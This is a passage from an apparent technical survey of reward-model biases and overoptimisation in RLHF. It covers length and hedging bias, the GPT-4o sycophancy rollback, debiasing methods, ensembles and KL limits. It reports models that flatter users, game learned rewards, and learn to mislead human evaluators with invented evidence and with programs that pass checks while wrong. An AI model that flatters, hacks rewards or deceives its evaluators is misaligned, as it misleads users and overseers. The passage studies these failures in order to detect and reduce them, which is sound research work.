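The third row comes from comparing answers of similar length before and after training. On WebGPT, nearly all the extra reward came from writing longer answers.

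The labels only mildly favored longer answers, but among answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap on each training pair. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the models had learned little from those pairs. Where the gap was large, the longer answer was usually the preferred one, and the models' most confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. Length was the main signal these models had learned.

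The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, so the win rates call for some caution, but such a bias can't fully explain them. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Removing the KL penalty cut the formula's win rate to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty stopped the policy from reaching the target length by repeating itself, so it had to write more descriptively. The experiment shows that these learned rewards added little to a crude formula, but it doesn't show that readers are happy with padding.

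### Newer models that penalise length

Developers have since worked to remove length bias from their training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the results of this work on five public reward models. Four are recent and rank at or near the top of RewardBench 2, and the fifth is a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model.

For each grade-school math problem in GSM8K, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a correct solution and a wrong one, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should score the expanded solution above the wrong one as often as it does the original correct solution.

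| Reward model | Concise correct beats wrong | Verbose correct beats wrong | Verbose correct beats wrong, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% score comes almost entirely from a preference for longer solutions. The newer models have the opposite bias. Expanding the correct solution lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy by 25 points, because it often scored a shorter wrong solution higher. Some of that drop may be justified, since a small model told to pad a solution can introduce new mistakes.

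"Overcorrected" is also too broad a label for these models. On RewardBench 2's more varied prompts, the four newer models still tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. So the same reward model can penalise length on one kind of prompt and reward it on another, and a developer has to check both.

### Confidence, order, agreement and familiar wording

Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to multiple-choice questions. Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the math questions, Skywork Llama 8B scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in 0.7%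 of cases, although admitting doubt about a wrong answer is the better behaviour. A policy trained on such scores learns to sound certain whether or not it is right.

The order of options in the prompt also affected accuracy. When the question ended with a list of four possible answers, Skywork Llama 8B's accuracy on math questions differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the difference was zero. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models generally favoured the first. This differs from the order bias of a language model that compares two answers side by side, which a scalar reward model can't have because it scores each answer separately.

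Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. To measure one form of it, Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is 12". The models then scored agreement with the user above the correct answer 24% to 63% of the time, with Skywork Qwen 8B the lowest and DeBERTa the highest. The AllenAI model did so 58% of the time, although it was among the most accurate on the math solutions.

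Finally, Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour the wording of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, they measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to the text, compared with the median of the other nine. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was unusually probable under Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Most of the other correlations were weaker, and the average absolute correlation for each reward model was about 0.1. Fein and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards familiar styles, but text typical of a fairly strong model may also be better, which could produce the same correlations.

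### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because the update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and changes to memory. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

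Adding a second signal to the reward can make training favour flattery, even if the primary signal hasn't changed. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score it 2 points below. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest answer leads by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. At a weight of 0.6, it trails by 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and training favours the flattering answer.

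The standard checks missed the problem. The new model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even if user numbers look good. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too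 much focus on short-term feedback.

The episode is weak evidence about reward models trained on labelled pairs, because thumbs ratings are collected differently. A user rates one answer without seeing an alternative, chooses whether to rate at all, and is often the person whose plan or opinion the answer is about. A hired labeler follows written instructions to compare two answers to the same prompt, which someone else usually wrote. OpenAI even credits its main reward signal with limiting the problem. Its explanation is an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed the ratings and kept the other changes, so the size of the ratings' contribution is unknown.

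### When a longer answer deserves its score

Correcting length bias requires defining it first, because longer answers are sometimes better. A user who asks for ways to revive a career may prefer five concrete ideas to three, and five take more words. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that people often prefer detailed answers for good reason, and that some prompts explicitly request length. Aiming for zero correlation between length and score on ordinary prompts would therefore be a mistake.

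Fein and colleagues use a better target, that length should not affect the score when correctness stays the same. This works for their math solutions because a program can check the final answer. For career advice, a developer would have to write matched pairs by hand, such as the same five ideas with and without filler. The developer would also need pairs in which the longer answer contains more ideas, because a reward model that judges only the first kind correctly may just prefer short answers.

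### Removing a direction from the hidden state

The cheapest remedy changes a finished reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues average the final hidden states of many verbose answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction **p** in the hidden state that roughly tracks verbosity. They then remove that direction from every new hidden state **h**:

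**h**_new = **h** − α(**p** · **h**)**p**,

where α = 1 removes it completely.

The two career answers from earlier have hidden states (1.0, −0.4, 0.5, 0.25) for A and (0.2, 0.6, −1.0, 0.25) for B. Suppose the third number tracks length. The head's weight on it is 0.2, so setting it to zero lowers A's score from 1.3 to 1.2 and raises B's from −0.4 to −0.2, which shrinks the gap from 1.7 to 1.4.

With a linear head, this is the same as replacing the head's weights **w** with **w** − α(**w** · **p**)**p**. A developer can therefore make the correction once and store it, with no extra computation per answer. Because the correction changes only the head, it can't supply information that the network never computed. In the math test, DeBERTa lost its length bias but scored 46.6%, no better than guessing.

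The correction worked well on the newer models, raising the AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. A similar correction for hedging almost eliminated the average penalty of 22.6 points. It also made the preference for direct answers depend more on whether the model was right. On a broad knowledge test, Skywork Llama 8B had favoured the direct version of the correct answer over the hedged version almost every time. After the correction, it did so 65% of the time on questions it judged correctly and 34% on questions it got wrong.

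Correcting for option order helped less consistently. DeBERTa's 37-point gap between first and last place on math questions fell to 9, but Skywork Llama 8B's 24-point gap only fell to 19.

This method did not fix sycophancy. On the mixed reasoning tasks, the correction cut Skywork Qwen 8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had got wrong by itself, it also cut agreement with correct suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8%. A linear classifier trained on the hidden state often did little better than chance at distinguishing the two kinds of agreement, which explains the trade-off. If both kinds lie along much the same direction, removing it removes both. Fein and colleagues also say that sensitivity to model-specific style resists a linear fix, since it appears to be spread over several directions and mixed with content.

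A length correction learned on one kind of text can increase length bias on another. The direction learned from math solutions lowered DeBERTa's rank correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067, but raised the AllenAI model's from 0.369 to 0.441. The AllenAI model had given longer answers lower scores on the math problems, so the correction raised the scores of long answers relative to short ones. On RewardBench 2, longer answers already tended to score higher, and the correction strengthened that tendency. Fein and colleagues regard the increase as the expected result of repairing an overcorrection, but it would be the wrong result for a developer who wanted less length bias on general prompts. The model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 also fell, from 79.8% to 77.9%.

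For best-of-64 selection on general prompts, they therefore built new directions from answers to similar prompts. According to a judge adjusted for length, selecting by the corrected scores gave better answers for four of the five reward models and worse ones for the AllenAI model. On math problems, the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and the average for the four newer models didn't change.

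The same experiment included a calibration method, published by Zeyu Huang and colleagues in 2025, that estimates the usual score at each length and subtracts it. On the general prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. Length bias should be measured within prompts because best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt.

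### Retraining to weaken the bias

Preference data can be balanced so that the longer answer wins as often as it loses. When Singhal and colleagues did this, the WebGPT reward model's correlation with length disappeared, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation barely moved. Balancing succeeded on Stack, where the policy trained with the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the simulated judges preferred its answers 57% of the time. Balancing seems to work if the data contains something besides length that the model can learn.

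Zhao and colleagues change the loss instead. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from length alone. In the final stage, they continue training the reward model on the pairs but penalize any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the predictions keep up as the bias changes. The predicted score rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a fixed penalty per token would have been too harsh on long answers.

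With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs in which people chose the longer answer, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on the others. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 70.1% to 69.8%. The model had judged some of the lost pairs correctly only because it favored length, but in others the longer answer may have deserved to win. The results were more encouraging when Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to relabel pairs for DPO. The resulting policy's average answer shrank from 254 tokens to 174, while its length-adjusted win rate over the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 58.6% to 62.2%.

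*Patterning in Practice* keeps all the training pairs but weights each one separately. The researchers first train a reward model as usual, then sample many slightly altered versions of its parameters that still fit the data. Across these versions, they check whether the loss on each training pair rises and falls with the loss on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, in which the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. If it does, giving that pair more weight should improve the model's performance on the hard comparisons. This estimated effect is called a susceptibility. A matrix calculation turns the susceptibilities into one weight per pair, and the researchers retrain the model from the start with those weights. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

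The first version of the method used three targets, one each for the easy, normal and hard comparisons. The second set separate targets for five subject areas. These are the results for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model:

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
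| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the model gained 14.2 points on the hard comparisons and lost 14.0 on the easy ones. Accuracy on the normal comparisons, where style gives no clue, fell slightly. The model relied less on style but didn't get better at recognising correct answers.

The results varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. Accuracy on hard chat comparisons rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, while accuracy on hard coding comparisons stayed at about 29%. The worst side effect was a fall from 96.3% to 52.2% on easy comparisons involving requests that touch on safety but should be answered. The good response to these requests is often a full answer and the bad one a short refusal, so a model that has learned to penalize length gets them wrong. The researchers traced much of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected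 response was a short refusal.

The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers took both the targets and the test from RM-Bench and also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings. Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model also worked for the 2- and 27-billion-parameter versions, but only partly for a Llama model.

### Using the reward model to find its own mistakes

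All these methods start from a bias that someone has already noticed. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, propose a method called REFORM that searches for unknown ones. It uses a language model trained to write good answers, but at each step it looks at the most probable next tokens and picks one that lowers the reward model's score. The result should be a good answer with an undeservedly low score. For the opposite error, a model trained on reversed preferences writes bad answers while the program picks tokens that raise the score. (The printed formula for the first case adds the term for fluent text where it should subtract it, so anyone implementing the method should check the sign.)

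REFORM keeps a generated answer only if the reward model misranks it against the other answer in the original pair. It then adds the corrected pair to the training data and trains a new reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang started from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, and the added pairs increased one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. On average, the new reward models lost less accuracy than the original ones when the test answers contained padding, repetition or misspelled harmful words, but they did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals.

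Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the net loss was about three pairs on the first and nine on the second, a small and uncertain drop. A larger risk is that the program makes a supposedly good answer bad while steering it towards a low score, which would add a wrong label to the data. Pathmanathan and Huang used GPT-4 and Gemini to check how often the answers kept their intended quality, and they suggest using human labels in practice. The method finds examples of failure but not their causes, and Pathmanathan and Huang don't expect it to find every kind of failure.

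### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A policy that can no longer raise its score by writing more may raise it another way. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with a simple length penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt and needs no value function. The reward was Skywork Llama 8B's score minus up to 8 points per 100 tokens.

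The strongest length penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. In the runs with no penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused both changes. A likely reason is that hedging adds words and reward models already score it low, so dropping it raises the reward in two ways.

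Length is also linked to agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could in principle encourage sycophancy, but it had no clear effect on it in their training runs.

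Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't rule out that the correction replaced one bias with another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same corrected reward model, with the same results on every such test, can improve one starting policy and make another worse, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. They also reviewed 30 publications on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

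A developer who corrects a reward model should therefore use it for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, preferably with two different starting policies, and compare the outputs with those from the uncorrected model. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, regardless of which one the correction was meant to fix. These measurements could still miss a shift towards some other feature.

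## When optimising the score makes outputs worse

A learned score still has errors after a developer has corrected the known biases. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning search for outputs with high scores, including scores that are high by mistake. Overoptimisation is the point in that search where the proxy reward keeps rising but the gold reward falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

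Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score no longer reflects what people wanted.

### Selecting for a score selects for its errors

Suppose a completion's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed across completions with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Picking the highest score out of 16 favours completions that the reward model overrates as much as it favours good ones. The winner scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 points. Half of that comes from error, so the winner's true value is on average only 1.25 points above the mean.

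With other amounts of noise, the real share of the gain is

variance of the true value / (variance of the true value + variance of the error).

An error half as spread out as the true value makes the share 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%.

This kind of noise inflates the winning completion's score but doesn't make the outputs worse. With 64 completions instead of 16, the winner's score is 3.3 points above the mean and its true value is 1.65 points above, so choosing from more completions still helps. Gao and colleagues prove that the true value keeps rising with the score if true values are normally distributed and the errors are either normal or confined to a narrow range.

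Rare, large errors can do more damage. Suppose a fault in the reward model adds 100 points to one completion in 1,000, regardless of quality. A best-of-16 sample seldom contains such a completion. A best-of-1,000 sample contains at least one 63% of the time, and one of them always wins, so the selected answer is usually of ordinary quality and the gold reward falls from its peak. In best-of-n sampling, however, independent errors can't push the average gold reward below its starting level. Improving a completion without changing its error never lowers its chance of winning, so the winners are on average at least as good as ordinary completions.

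Outputs become worse than they were at the start only if the reward model's errors depend on what the completion contains. Suppose the labeled answers to the career prompt had between one and five ideas, and the answer with more ideas usually won. A reward model that adds a point per idea is right about all of those answers. A policy trained on it may write ten ideas and then forty, and the score keeps rising even though nobody wants forty. Gao and colleagues expect that such failures on answers unlike the training data caused most of the decline they measured, though their experiments didn't isolate the cause.

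### The 2022 measurements

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, in place of human labellers. In each of 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, the one with the higher gold score was the winner. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

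The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α controls the early rise and β the later decline, and both differ between the two methods. The researchers found the formulas by trying several shapes, so the formulas describe the data but have no theory behind them. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

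The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (The paper's caption for a chart of maximum gold scores gives α/(2β), which is the peak's location rather than its height.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β*d*.

An invented case shows the two shapes, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.24 for reinforcement learning:

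| *d* | KL divergence (nats) | *n* needed for best-of-n | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 36 | | | 1.02 |
| 8 | 64 | | | 0.81 |
| 12 | 144 | | | 0.04 |

With best-of-n sampling, output quality peaks at 147 samples, and using 22,000 samples gives no better results than using six. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks when the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.08.

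In the real experiments too, reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Best-of-n only chooses among answers sampled from the initial policy, whereas each PPO update starts from the policy the last update produced. A KL limit that works for one method therefore can't be used to set the limit for the other. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward.

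Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward declined more gently. A larger, 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a more capable policy does not find the reward model's faults sooner, though the comparison covers only two policy sizes.

The amount of data had a less regular effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely changed the held-out loss, which was 0.684 against 0.686 for one pass (guessing gives 0.693). One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues warn that some of OpenAI's other internal results contradicted their finding that larger models need about as many comparisons as smaller ones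 to start improving on chance, so 2,000 should not be treated as a general minimum.

### How far a given dataset lets you go

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats, the largest attainable gain in gold reward is roughly

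σ√(2 · min{*K*, log(*pM*)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward among ordinary answers and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Each part of the formula is a separate limit. If gold rewards are normally distributed, no policy within *K* nats of the starting policy can gain more than σ√(2*K*). Best-of-16 is consistent with this. It is 1.84 nats from the starting policy, so the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and choosing the best answer with a perfect score would gain 1.77. The other limit comes from the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt, and the best of *m* random draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log *m*) standard deviations above the average when *m* is large. Optimising beyond what the comparisons can support doesn't increase the gold reward and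 risks lowering it.

A 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model supplied the labels. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on datasets of *M* comparisons, with *M* ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the researchers took 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, tried best-of-n at many values of *n*, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They fitted these peaks with a constant plus a multiple of √(log *M*). For the smallest proxy, the fit had an R² of 0.992 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.803 for √*M* and 0.571 for *M* itself. Across the three proxy sizes, R² was between 0.97 and 0.99. With noisy labels, a third of which disagreed with the gold ranking, it was about 0.95 to 0.96.

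The evidence that returns on data diminish quickly is strong, but the evidence for the square root is much weaker. Plain log *M* reached 0.990 on the smallest proxy and did very slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log *M*) and log *M* are nearly straight-line functions of each other, so telling them apart would take a much wider range. The larger datasets also had more prompts, at a fixed 300 comparisons each, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

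The theory treats the value of each answer as unrelated to the others. If that were true, comparisons would give no information about answers that no labeler had seen, and the proxies would have produced no gains on the 128 new prompts. Aouad and colleagues use *p* to represent generalisation, but nobody knows its value for a real dataset. The formula fits the data well, but it is safer not to treat it as an explanation.

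The recommended KL budget is about log(*pM*) nats, where *M* is the number of comparisons, so collecting ten times as many comparisons adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, whatever *p* is. In best-of-n, 2.3 more nats correspond to about ten times as many samples. A developer who has found by testing that 50 samples per prompt work best can therefore try about 500 after collecting ten times the data. This scaling doesn't carry over directly to PPO, which uses KL less efficiently. Aouad and colleagues found that the same curve fitted when they approximated the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers, but they did not run reinforcement learning itself.

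### When the gold standard is wrong as well

Both studies used a reward model as the gold standard, and an example from Gao and colleagues shows that such a model can be wrong. The prompt is a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 picked the right answer, "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a confused sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. The experiment counts this as overoptimisation, because the proxy score rose while the gold score fell. But best-of-30,000 picked an answer about potholes, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

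People make mistakes of this kind too, and a reward model can learn to repeat them. A larger reward model, or more labels from the same people, would reduce the model's own errors but make it reproduce the people's errors more exactly.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this optimisation affects the people who judge the outputs. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers: questions about long passages, and programming problems. For the passage questions, they used two learned reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitates how their evaluators checked programs.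 Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program.

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

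Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, people judging its passage answers did worse than chance. People judging passages still used the full three minutes, and people judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's than on the original's, so they hadn't stopped trying.

The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more believable invented evidence, including made-up statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests evaluators wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead in a comparison run, correctness improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement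 learning itself.

The programming result is weaker evidence about learned reward models, because a formula supplied the reward. The evaluators also had limited time, and would presumably have caught more errors with an hour per program. But labelers who produce training data work under time limits too. The models were small by today's standards, and stronger ones would probably be at least as good at sounding convincing.

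### What the logs show

A rising reward curve looks the same in a good run and in an overoptimised one, so developers need a second measure to tell them apart. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tracked the proxy reward and the win rate, which is how often another language model preferred the policy's answers to the SFT model's. In a PPO run with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the win rate fell from about step 1,500 to step 2,500 while the reward kept climbing. After about step 2,600 the win rate went to zero and the reward collapsed as well, so a developer watching only the reward would have noticed the problem about a thousand steps late.

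Other measurements can also reveal overoptimisation. In a run with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, answers more than doubled in length, and the value function's loss was less stable than in a run with bounded rewards. Reading samples is an even quicker check. One overoptimised policy, asked for slides on microchips in aerospace, wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens". Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with a trip to Las Vegas, praised the beaches and snorkelling at length without comparing the prices. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and stray special characters as further signs. Lambert also recommends monitoring benchmarks that post-training normally barely changes, such as the knowledge test MMLU, because a drop of 10 to 20 points means something is badly broken.

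A developer with no budget for new labels can split the comparisons in two and train a reward model on each half. The developer then trains the policy on one model's score and logs both. Lambert reproduces a result from Bai and colleagues (2022) in which the two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which gains in the score used for training no longer raised the other. The check catches errors specific to one half of the data, but if both halves contain the same mistake, both scores keep rising.

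None of this would have caught the problem that Wen and colleagues found, because human approval was rising. Catching it requires scoring the model throughout the training run on some prompts whose answers can be verified by a program or by an expert with enough time.

### Stopping early and limiting KL divergence

The simplest remedy is to keep the checkpoint from before the decline. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no better. They trained policies with penalties of different strengths and plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence. All the runs followed the same curve, and a stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on it. At a given KL divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy rewards but no higher gold rewards. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Lambert is more favourable, writing that a stronger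 penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence.

Even if a penalty has only the same effect as early stopping, it is still useful because it applies throughout the run and doesn't depend on someone noticing when output quality peaks. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate. The right strength is hard to choose. If the penalty is too weak, outputs still get worse, and if it is too strong, the policy improves less than it could have.

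### Asking several reward models

If a high score is one reward model's mistake, other reward models may not share it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random starting weights of the head and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Here are two invented answers, with a multiple of 0.5:

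| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Second answer | 3.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 | 1.04 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

The mean prefers the second answer because one model overrates it badly. The other two rules prefer the first.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and deliberately made a quarter of the training labels wrong. Best-of-n overoptimised under the mean but not under the other two rules, even at 12,500 samples. The final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models, or about 30% higher with clean labels. In PPO, the same two rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent it and ended with a clearly lower gold reward.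 However, the single models may have been weak baselines, because they trained every reward model for five epochs instead of the usual one. This can cause overfitting to wrong labels, and the resulting errors differ between random seeds.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) also found, in *Helping or Herding?*, that ensembles beat single reward models. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But even these didn't eliminate reward hacking, because on some kinds of answer all the members made similar errors.

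In the signal-and-noise calculation, if value and error have equal variance, half of the gain from one reward model is real. Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth and raises the real share to 83%. If half of the error variance is common to all five, the real share reaches only 62.5%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a larger ensemble converges on the policy that is best for the members' average score, including any bias they share.

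Running five reward models also takes five times as much computation as running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes one reward model with three linear heads, which adds almost no computation. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this reduced the overoptimisation seen with a single head. Because the heads share a backbone, they presumably share more errors than separate models would, so this is a low-compute first step but does not replace a varied ensemble.

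### Putting a ceiling on the reward

Fu and colleagues keep the reward model and change the reward that PPO receives. They score the policy's answer and an SFT model's answer to the same prompt, and use the logistic function of the gap between the scores as the reward. If the answers score 1.3 and −0.4, like the two career answers earlier, the reward is 0.85, which is the predicted chance that people prefer the policy's answer. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004, so the policy gets little extra reward for extreme scores. Those scores are also the least reliable, because the predicted preference no longer tracked the win rate well once it passed about 0.8. A bounded reward is also easier for the value function to predict.

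They compared this with seven other remedies on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, after one epoch of PPO. The win rates are against the SFT model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and an adjustment for length:

| Reward given to PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Score from five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% |
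| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Logistic function of the gap | 70.8% |

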